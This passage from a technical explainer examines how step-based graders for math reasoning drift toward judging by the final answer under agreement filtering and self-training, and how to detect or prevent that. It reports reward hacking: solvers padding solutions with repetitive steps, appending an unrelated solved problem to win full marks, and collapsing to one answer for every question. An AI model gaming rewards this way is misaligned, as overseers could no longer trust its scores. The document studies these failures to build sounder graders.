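Suppose the developer collects another 1,000 solutions with the same mix: 480 sound solutions with right answers, 120 flawed solutions with right answers, and 400 flawed solutions with wrong answers. The grader from round one could be answer-based, step-based or something in between. For simplicity, assume that a fully answer-based grader approves all the solutions with right answers and no others, and that a fully step-based grader approves all the sound solutions and no others.

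| | Original grader, round 1 | Answer-based grader, round 2 | Step-based grader, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed right answers caught, then discarded | 60 | 0 | 120 |
| Solutions kept | 836 | 1,000 | 880 |
| False labels among those kept | 60 | 120 | 0 |

The answer-based grader always agrees with the answer check, so the filter removes nothing and the next grader trains on 1,000 labels that only repeat that check. A grader that read the steps perfectly would disagree with 12% of these labels, up from 7.2% in round one, which increases the pressure to grade by the answer.

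The filter removes all 120 cases where the step-based grader correctly disagreed with the final answer, but the grader doesn't necessarily lose the skill. The remaining 880 labels are all correct, and a grader that already checks the steps fits them perfectly, so training on them doesn't push it to change. Continuing to train the same grader should therefore be fairly safe. Restarting from the base model each round is riskier, because the new grader could learn to predict whether the final answer is correct instead of checking the steps, and that would fit the 880 labels just as well.

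Real step-based graders miss some flaws, though, and their misses return as labels that favor grading by the answer.

Tracking agreement with the answer check would mislead a developer, because agreement rises from 83.6% to 100% if the grader becomes answer-based but only to 88% if it becomes step-based. No grader that catches all 120 flawed right answers can agree more than 88% of the time. At 95% agreement, a grader disagrees on only 50 solutions, so it has caught at most 50 of the 120. If human checks of a small sample show how common flawed right answers are, a developer can estimate this ceiling and treat agreement above it as a simple warning sign.

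The loss can be faster for a grader that scores each step before it sees the answer. Let p again be the share of similar steps that the original grader flags, and v the share whose solutions reach the right answer. If each new grader flags a kind of step exactly as often as its training labels did, then after n rounds

odds of a flag = p / (1 − p) × ((1 − v) / v)ⁿ

| Kind of step | Before filtering | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
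|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake like Ann's, 95% of solutions still succeed | 90% | 32% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Sound step on a hard problem, 20% of solutions succeed | 5% | 17% | 46% | 77% |

Over repeated rounds, the grader flags fewer steps of the kinds that usually lead to a right answer and more of the kinds that usually don't. In the limit, it gives a yes-or-no forecast of success, which is cruder than a value model's forecast.

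This is close to a worst case because it assumes that the grader learns a separate flagging rate for each kind of step. The grader might instead apply what it learned about arithmetic from other solutions. But a grader that always outputs the more likely label would stop flagging mistakes like Ann's after one round, because 32% is less than half.

### Are the steps and the answer two independent views?

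Self-training tends to work better when a second source of labels makes different mistakes. Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell turned this idea into a method called co-training in 1998. In one of their examples, two classifiers learn to classify web pages. One uses the words on a page, the other uses the words in links pointing to it, and each labels pages for the other to learn from.

Their analysis assumes that either view would be enough to identify the type of page, and that the views are independent among pages of the same type. One classifier's mistakes then act like random noise for the other, which can average them out.

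Checking the final answer can't show whether a solution that reaches the right answer is sound, however much data the developer collects. A step grader and an answer check therefore can't be treated as two views of soundness.

The second assumption also fails in the invented example. If the grader were independent of the answer check, it would flag flawed solutions at the same rate whether their answers were right or wrong. It flags 73% of flawed solutions overall, but 80% of those with wrong answers and only 50% of those with right answers, which the answer check cannot catch.

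Some real graders come closer, including the Qwen team's filtered 7-billion-parameter grader. A grader trained on answer-filtered labels may also lose its independence by learning to make the same mistakes as the answer check.

Even with perfect independence, the filter would still remove every flag the grader raised on a right-answer solution. The kept data would contain fewer false labels (about 32 instead of 60, if the grader flagged 73% of all flawed solutions). In co-training, a classifier learns most from examples that it would have gotten wrong and the other view gets right, and a verdict filter removes those examples. The answer check also can't learn from the grader, because it is a fixed program.

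### Networks that drift into agreement

*Decoupling "when to update" from "how to update"* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2017) addresses a related problem in image classification with unreliable labels. Its method is based on the observation that a good classifier eventually gets most correctly labeled examples right, so if it learns only from its apparent errors, most of the remaining updates come from wrong labels. The paper proposes training two networks and updating both only on examples where their predictions differ. The networks start from different random points because identical networks would never disagree and so would never learn. The label still determines the direction of each update, but not whether one happens.

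They proved that the method settles quickly for the perceptron, a simple linear classifier, when a fixed share μ of the labels is flipped at random. Their bound on the expected number of updates is proportional to 1/(1 − 2μ)², so it is 25 times as high with 40% of labels flipped as with none. The method can still settle on a poor result. They constructed a case in which the error rate probably stays above one in eight even with perfect labels.

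In Co-teaching, Han and colleagues instead had each of the two networks pick the small-loss examples in a batch for the other to learn from. Early in training, a small loss suggests that an example's label is correct, because deep networks tend to learn clean, regular patterns before they memorize wrong labels. Picking examples this way is itself a kind of agreement filter, since a small loss means that the network's prediction fits the label. But each network trains on the examples the other picked, so its biases don't feed straight back into itself.

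That protection wears off. In *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2019) showed that the two networks gradually come to make the same predictions, so each is in effect selecting its own data. Their method, Co-teaching+, keeps only the examples on which the networks disagree, then exchanges the small-loss ones between the networks.

Their main test on a harder dataset used Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of images, with half the training labels changed at random. Ordinary training reached 19.6% accuracy, Decoupling 22.6%, Co-teaching 37.1% and Co-teaching+ 41.2%. Disagreement alone helped little because many of the examples the networks disagreed about had wrong labels. It was useful when combined with a way of judging which labels to trust.

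This supports the general worry that training pushes models towards consensus and wastes the benefit of having two. It applies only partly to step graders, mainly because their wrong labels are of a different kind. Networks are slow to learn random label errors because those errors have no pattern. The false labels that survive a verdict filter all pair a right answer with the label "sound". A grader could learn that pattern early, and its loss on those examples would then be small.

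Yu, Han and colleagues also tested a more systematic kind of error, in which 45% of the labels changed to one particular other class. With these errors, Co-teaching+ did no better than Co-teaching (26.5% against 27.4%). Two graders fine-tuned from the same language model would probably miss many of the same flaws from the start, much as the two strong completers in *Athena* did.

### Training on the majority answer

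With language models, the clearest collapse occurs in training loops that have no answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter math model write 32 solutions to each problem and treated the most common answer as correct. They then used reinforcement learning to reward solutions that matched that answer, so the model supplied its own labels throughout training.

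At first this worked surprisingly well. When the model trained on MATH or on old AIME problems, its peak accuracy on new competition problems was about the same as when it trained with true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 problems, its accuracy was also similar until between 400 and 600 training steps, then fell sharply just as its reward jumped. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question.

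There is nothing mysterious about this, because the reward measures only consistency. A model that answers "7" to every problem agrees with itself perfectly.

A verdict filter prevents that particular collapse, since a grader that called every solution sound would match the answer check on only 600 of the 1,000 solutions. But it still allows the answer-based grader, which also achieves perfect agreement without doing the intended task. A developer watching the reward in one case, or the agreement rate in the other, would see steady improvement.

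Shafayat and colleagues found three remedies that helped. The first was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small labeled set, 1% the size of DAPO. The second was to train on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse. The third was to take the majority answers from the original model before training and never update them. These fixed labels gave about the same accuracy and kept training stable.

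The third remedy could be adapted to step graders by having the original grader label all the data and filtering it once, so that later graders never determine their own training labels. That would prevent the compounding in the table of flagging rates, but not the first round's damage. Shafayat and colleagues measured only whether final answers were right, so their experiments don't show how the validity of the steps changed before the collapse.

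### The consensus trap

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains why majority rewards become less accurate during training. Suppose the right answer is 12, and out of ten attempts four give 15, three give 9 and three give 20. The majority reward wrongly goes to the four attempts that give 15, but the other six correctly get nothing, so 60% of the rewards are correct. Training then makes 15 more common. Once nine of the ten attempts give it, only 10% of the rewards are correct.

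They call this the consensus trap. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on majority answers, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to about 80%, although the majority answer was right about 70% of the time throughout.

Their remedy is to have the same model act as a verifier. For each problem, the verifier checks up to eight solutions that reached the majority answer, and the problem stays in the training data only if the verifier approves more than half of them. Training rewards the verifier for approving solutions with the majority answer and for rejecting a solution with the least common answer. It never uses the true answers, unlike *RL Tango*, which also trains a solver and a verifier together.

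This is agreement filtering by verdict, with the majority answer in place of an answer key. The verifier is never rewarded for correctly rejecting the majority answer. If it rejects that answer, the problem is dropped, and a rejection outvoted by the verifier's other checks earns no reward. Yet the share of incorrect samples that the verifier filtered out rose from about 22% to nearly 50% during training, while it wrongly discarded only about 5% of correct ones.

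That is the closest thing to evidence for the hopeful version of round two, in which the grader keeps catching errors even though the filter keeps discarding those catches. Presumably the verifier learned what mistakes look like from the rare answers, where rejection was rewarded, and then recognized similar mistakes behind popular ones. However, all of its catches were wrong answers. If most attempts at Ann's problem end at 7, her solution gets the target "correct" despite its flaw. Pan and colleagues scored the verifier on whole solutions and didn't measure whether it could judge steps.

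Two of their other tests show how easily such a verifier can stop working. One used a similar setup but a different training algorithm, and did not balance approvals and rejections in the training targets. The verifier ended up rejecting nearly everything. The other test removed the model's extended reasoning. Its checks, which were rewarded only for their verdicts, shrank from over 500 tokens to almost nothing within 100 steps. The verifier wrote little more than "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong", and was less accurate than the version that reasoned first.

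### A teacher with the reference solution

A retraining loop is safer if it uses outside information that the model lacks. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) use the fact that a model finds mistakes more easily when it can see a correct solution. They show one copy of a verifier the reference solution, which provides much more information than an answer key, and train another copy to write the same feedback without seeing it. The training also rewards verdicts that correctly judge whether the final answer is right.

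The verifier was tested in a refinement loop, where a model writes a solution, reads the verifier's feedback and tries again, for up to 20 rounds. On hard math problems, an 8-billion-parameter model ended with 20.6% of its answers correct with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. Training the verifier with rewards for its verdicts alone helped only marginally. With the untrained verifier, scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed flat.

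One of Wu and Raghunathan's experiments comes close to measuring independent information. They replaced the verifier's verdicts with the correct ones, so the solver always knew whether its answer was right, and changed only the written feedback. Feedback from the untrained verifier raised accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare message that the solution seemed to be incorrect, and the trained verifier's feedback added another 3.2 points. The feedback evidently contained something useful that the answer check didn't. But the solver revises only rejected solutions, so the experiment doesn't cover flawed reasoning that reaches a right answer, and they had no step labels to check the criticisms against directly.

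It isn't clear how their verifier would treat Ann's solution. The reference would show 2 × 2 where she wrote 2 + 2, so the informed copy might point out the mistake. Or it might approve the solution because the final 7 matches, as the physics checkers often did when they had an answer key. The reward for verdicts would favor approval either way.

These results also provide little evidence about repeated retraining, because the 20 rounds refine one solution with a fixed verifier. Wu and Raghunathan later trained the solver with the verifier's feedback, but only once and with the verifier frozen. The solver improved from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems even when it worked alone, but they didn't train a new verifier on the better solver's mistakes.

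### Can the critic improve along with the model?

*AudioRSI* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) does update the critic repeatedly. Its model answers multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. The model writes eight answers to each question, each with its own reasoning. The critic, a copy of the same model, listens to the recording and compares the reasoning in pairs. Each answer's reward is the sum of a score for correctness, a score for following the format, and the share of comparisons that its reasoning won. After every 200 training steps, the current model can take over as the critic.

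This reward keeps the critic's objections to right answers, which a verdict filter discards. Suppose one correct answer wins six of its seven comparisons and another wins two. Leaving out the format reward, they receive 1.86 and 1.29, so training favors the better-argued one. The model never trains on its own judgments, so it gets better at judging only if that ability improves along with its ability to answer.

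The published results are mostly about the model's answers. On MMAU, a test of audio understanding, the model scored 76.1% with a critic refreshed every 200 steps, 75.1% with one refreshed every 1,000 steps, 75.1% with a different model as a frozen judge, and 74.6% with no critic. It also scored 74.6% with a critic refreshed every 50 steps, so refreshing the critic too often erased the gain.

The whole range is 15 questions out of 1,000, with a single training run per setting. Fan, Ren and colleagues also used the same test to choose the 200-step period. On three other benchmarks, the model beat the version without a critic by 0.4 to 3.1 points, which supports having a critic but doesn't show that refreshing it helps.

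The evidence on the critic's judgment consists of four examples, and three annotators working independently agreed with the critic on all of them. In three of the examples, only one of the two answers was right and the critic preferred it, so a critic that compared only the answers would have done as well. In the fourth, both answers correctly identified a car driving down a street, and the critic faulted one for describing the engine as idling. This rather mild error is the only case among the four of a right answer with a wrong reason.

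True answers remain part of the reward throughout, and they also determine which model becomes the critic. The current model replaces the existing critic only if it answers a batch of training questions at least as accurately. This rule should exclude a model that has collapsed, but it would accept one that had become better at answering and worse at judging reasoning. Fan, Ren and colleagues could test for this by giving each successive critic the same human-labeled pairs of solutions, in which both answers are right but only one line of reasoning is sound.

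## How can disagreements be used instead of discarded?

When a step grader rejects a solution that has the right final answer, a verdict filter discards the case without any check on whether the grader was correct. Developers can instead use these cases to train a different model, or label them using a source other than the final answer.

### Filtering the solver's data

Ye and colleagues use disagreements to choose which solutions a solver should learn from. Their method, PROF (short for process consistency filter), runs during reinforcement learning with rewards for right answers, and the grader itself never changes. For each problem, it works like this:

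1. The solver writes eight solutions, and a program checks the final answers.
2. The grader scores every step, and PROF averages the step scores for each solution.
3. PROF separates the right answers from the wrong ones and ranks each group by average score.
4. It keeps four solutions, as close to two right and two wrong as possible. It takes the right ones with the highest averages and the wrong ones with the lowest. (In a variant, it picks the wrong ones at random.)

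The separate rankings matter because solutions with wrong answers often contain many good steps. When Ye and colleagues ranked all the solutions together, the filter dropped too many of those with wrong answers and performed worst of all the variants.

In their sample, dropping the lower-scoring half of the solutions with right answers removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, compared with the 50% that a random cut would remove. The flawed share fell from about 26% to about 18%. About two-thirds of the dropped solutions were sound, but replacing them takes only some computation, since the solver can always generate more.

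Averaging the step scores can hide a flaw, because a ten-step solution with one step scored 0 and the rest scored 1 still averages 0.9. Ranking by the lowest step score instead led to slightly worse final answers (50.9% against 51.7%), but that test can't show which rule removes more flawed reasoning.

The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks.

| Solver | Reward for final answers only | Step scores added to the reward | PROF, wrong answers picked at random | PROF, both groups ranked |
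|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Adding the step scores to the reward backfired in every case. The 7-billion-parameter solver learned to write long, repetitive solutions because these raised its average step score. PROF is harder to exploit this way, but not immune. As the solver wrote more solutions per problem (up to 16) while PROF still kept only four, accuracy rose and then fell.

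PROF improved reasoning quality only slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 8% of right answers from a solver trained on final answers alone, and in 6% of those from a solver trained with PROF. If these audits are comparable with the earlier one, which found flaws in 26%, training on final answers alone had already removed most of the flaws.

PROF depends on the grader's independent information. All the solutions in the right-answer group have A = 1, so a grader that scored solutions only by their answers would give them all the same score. PROF would then choose among them at random, and random filtering did only slightly better than no filtering. The real grader did better than that. Among right answers, knowing which half a solution fell into removes about 0.03 of the 0.83 bits of uncertainty about whether it is sound. (The exact score would remove more.)

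Suppose a developer retrained the grader on the solutions that PROF kept, using the grader's own scores as labels. The right-answer solutions that the grader had scored low would mostly be gone, and about 18% of the remaining ones would be flawed but have fairly high scores. This would have much the same effect as a verdict filter. The discarded half would be more useful for improving the grader, because a reviewer would find a flaw in about 35% of those solutions.

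The same approach can help when choosing among finished attempts. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) first keeps the AI agents' attempts that a model predicts will succeed, then uses step scores to choose among them. This improved results for every agent model tested.

### Comparing wrong answers only with each other

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) keeps all the solutions and adjusts the step scores instead. For each problem, the method averages the step scores of the solutions with wrong answers and subtracts that average from each of those solutions' scores. It leaves the scores of solutions with right answers unchanged. It then adds a multiple of each solution's score to that solution's advantage.

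In one of their examples, the solver must maximize an expression in four variables. It assumes all four are equal and gets 3/4, but the true maximum is about 0.81. The argument is fluent, so the grader gives it 0.736. The other wrong solutions are fluent too, and the group's average is 0.643. Subtracting that average gives the solution a bonus based on 0.093 instead of 0.736.

This keeps fluent wrong answers from earning a large bonus as a group. Among right answers, a flawed solution with a low step score still gets a bonus, but a smaller one than a sound solution with a high score. The step scores matter most when all the attempts at a problem have right answers, because the solver then learns nothing from the outcome reward.

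With eight solutions per problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter solver reached 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 68.4% when it trained on final answers alone and 67.8% without the subtraction. With a 7-billion-parameter solver, the method did best on three of six benchmarks, but training only on final answers beat it on the other three. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues measured only final answers, so we don't know whether the reasoning behind the correct ones improved.

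They also compare their results with those Ye and colleagues published for PROF. Their own solver scored higher on four of five benchmarks but much lower on MinervaMath (22.4% against 30.0%). The two teams trained their solvers differently, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

### Paying for a second opinion

When the grader and the answer check disagree, a human reviewer can settle which was right. In the invented example of 1,000 solutions, the grader flags 84 of the 600 solutions with right answers. A reliable reviewer who read all 84 would confirm 60 flaws and correct 24 false alarms. If the reviewer instead read 84 right-answer solutions chosen at random, they would find only about 17 flaws.

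But the grader also misses 60 flawed solutions among the 516 it approved. A developer who reviews only the flagged solutions will never find them, so it makes sense to spend part of the budget on a random sample of the approved ones, even though only about one in nine is flawed.

Developers more often choose which cases to label by the grader's uncertainty, a strategy called active learning. Duan and colleagues put many small classifiers, or heads, on top of one language model. They send a solution for labeling if, on any step up to the first predicted error, the heads' average prediction is less than 95% confident or the heads disagree noticeably. On a pool of 100,000 solutions, this method used half the labels and matched the ProcessBench score from labeling everything, and it beat random selection by 3.3 points with the same number of labels.

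Their labels came from another language model, QwQ-32B. *OPV* (2025) instead has human experts label the most uncertain solutions in each round, marking where the error is and explaining it.

Both methods miss mistakes that the grader makes confidently. If every head is 99% sure that Ann's first step is fine, nobody will review it. Because the heads share a language model, they are likely to share its blind spots. A grader that drifts towards grading by the final answer could become more confident in flawed solutions that reach the right answer, and send fewer of them for review.

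### Contrasting a good step with a bad one

A grader can also learn from pairs of steps that continue the same partial solution. For Ann's problem, one continuation could be "2 × 2 = 4" and the other "2 + 2 = 4". Both lead to 7, so checking the final answer can't distinguish them, but labeling each step can.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* introduces a method called PRISM that trains on such pairs. If r₁ is the grader's score for the good step and r₂ its score for the bad one, the loss is

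−log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The loss falls as the good step's score rises above the bad one's. The human labels in PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. PRISM expands these to about 220,000 by also using the same solution's later steps as bad continuations. In Ann's problem, "4 + 3 = 7" would be a bad first step because nothing has yet shown where the 4 comes from.

That could help with missing and shuffled steps, which the graders in the VAIR tests often accepted. But it could also teach a grader to reject reasonable shortcuts.

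Training the Qwen team's filtered 7-billion-parameter grader this way cut the share of wrong steps it approved from 69.3% to 47.1% on PRMBench, another test of step grading. The training also nearly tripled the share of correct steps the grader rejected, from 4.3% to 12.7%, which is a real drawback. The new grader balanced the two kinds of error better across a range of thresholds, so it isn't simply stricter.

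PRISM also filters for agreement. It discards any pair for which the grader scores the bad step above the good one, on the grounds that such pairs are too hard to learn from reliably. If the grader scored Ann's addition above the multiplication, PRISM would drop that pair.

Other methods create the bad steps. *StructReward* (2026) takes solutions with right answers and has a strong language model rewrite exactly one step to introduce an error, leaving the rest unchanged. Unless the rewritten step states the answer, the solution still has the right answer but now contains an error in a known place. A verdict filter removes exactly these cases.

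*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) corrupts one step and recomputes the later ones. This makes the solution more consistent, but the error will usually carry through to the final answer, and a grader could again learn to judge by that answer. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) avoids that shortcut by training its reasoning grader on flawed solutions without showing it the final answers. However, a grader trained on any planted errors may learn to recognize the style of the rewriting instead of the mistake.

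### Asking a model again, or reading its probabilities

Rahman and colleagues used a majority vote over 16 checks, which needs no reference answer. A 7-billion-parameter solver trained with their best grader's verdicts as the reward averaged 47.4% on six math benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained with the answer key.

The solver also learned to get full marks by appending an unrelated problem that it had already solved, which the grader scored instead of the real one. The solver's accuracy on the real problems fell to nearly zero. This stopped when Rahman and colleagues restricted the format.

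Voting reduces random mistakes but makes consistent ones more common. Suppose each check has a 60% chance of flagging a flawed step, independently of the others. A majority of the 16 checks will flag it 72% of the time. If each check has only a 40% chance, a majority will flag it just 14% of the time.

Checks by different models help only if the models make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four language models from different developers answer the same questions and counted how often all four gave the same wrong answer. This happened on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 4% of OlympiadBench problems and 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A model judging another model's answer is likely to approve a mistake that it would also make.

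Using one model as both solver and judge is riskier still. In Liu's tests on 2024 AIME problems, a model scored its own 12 solutions to each problem, and the ones it picked were right 30.0% of the time. Its most common answer was right 36.7% of the time, and the answer favored by the four models was right 56.7% of the time. But these tests cover only final answers, and we can't judge Ann's first step from the fact that four models all answer 7.

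Gadetsky and colleagues use neither human labels nor answers. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and read off the probability that a language model gives to each sign. Suppose the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.7 after Ann's first step and 0.9 after her second. The possible labels then score as follows:

- No error: 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63
- First error in step 1: 0.3
- First error in step 2: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07

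Here the model would miss the flaw. To improve on such judgments, Gadetsky and colleagues put several solutions in a row, so the labels on earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. They then train a grader to choose labels that score well for the whole row.

The resulting grader averaged an F1 of about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same language model judging each solution separately and 56.5 for the 7-billion-parameter grader that the Qwen team trained on human labels. The method avoids pushing the grader towards the answer key, but it trains the grader on the starting model's own judgments, so it won't correct any kind of mistake that model consistently accepts. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* also found that a grader trained on pseudo-labels did very poorly at locating errors.

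### A test set that stays out of training

Whatever labels a developer uses, the most direct safeguard is a fixed test set of solutions that reach the right answer, some with flawed reasoning and some with sound reasoning, in which people have marked any errors. After each round of retraining, the developer reports how many of the flawed solutions the grader catches and how many of the sound ones it wrongly rejects. Both numbers are necessary because a grader that rejects everything would catch every flawed solution.

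In an invented example of what this would reveal, each round uses 1,000 new solutions with the same mix as in the earlier example. For simplicity, the grader performs equally well on these and on the test set.

| | Original grader | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| False alarms on sound solutions | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Flawed right answers caught | 50% | 35% | 20% |
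| Agreement with the answer check | 83.6% | 90.6% | 95.0% |
| Agreement with human labels of soundness | 83.6% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Independent information | 0.09 bits | 0.07 bits | 0.04 bits |

The grader's agreement with both the answer check and human labels rises in both rounds, but it now catches only 24 of the 120 solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, down from 60. Even a developer with accurate labels for all 1,000 solutions could conclude from the overall score that the grader was improving.

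Part of that drop could come from a higher threshold for rejecting solutions, since false alarms fell too. To check, the developer can adjust each grader's threshold until they all reject the same share of sound solutions, then compare how many flaws they catch. If detection still falls, the grader has become worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed.

The test set needs enough flawed cases to show a change. With 100 flawed cases, a detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. With all 521 from ProcessBench, the margin is about 4. ProcessBench is a reasonable starting point because it also has 1,179 sound solutions with right answers, but its solutions come from models available in 2024, and newer solvers may make different mistakes. A developer could keep ProcessBench for comparison and add a smaller set of solutions from the current solver.

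It also helps to check whether the grader identifies the right step, and to report results on easy and hard problems separately. The developer shouldn't use the set to choose between versions of the grader, because repeated selection would gradually fit the grader to those cases.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a similar running check on a judge that supplies rewards to a solver. The judge accepted 9–10% of wrong answers throughout training. That is reassuring about wrong answers, but a judge could pass this check while losing its ability to catch flawed reasoning behind correct answers.
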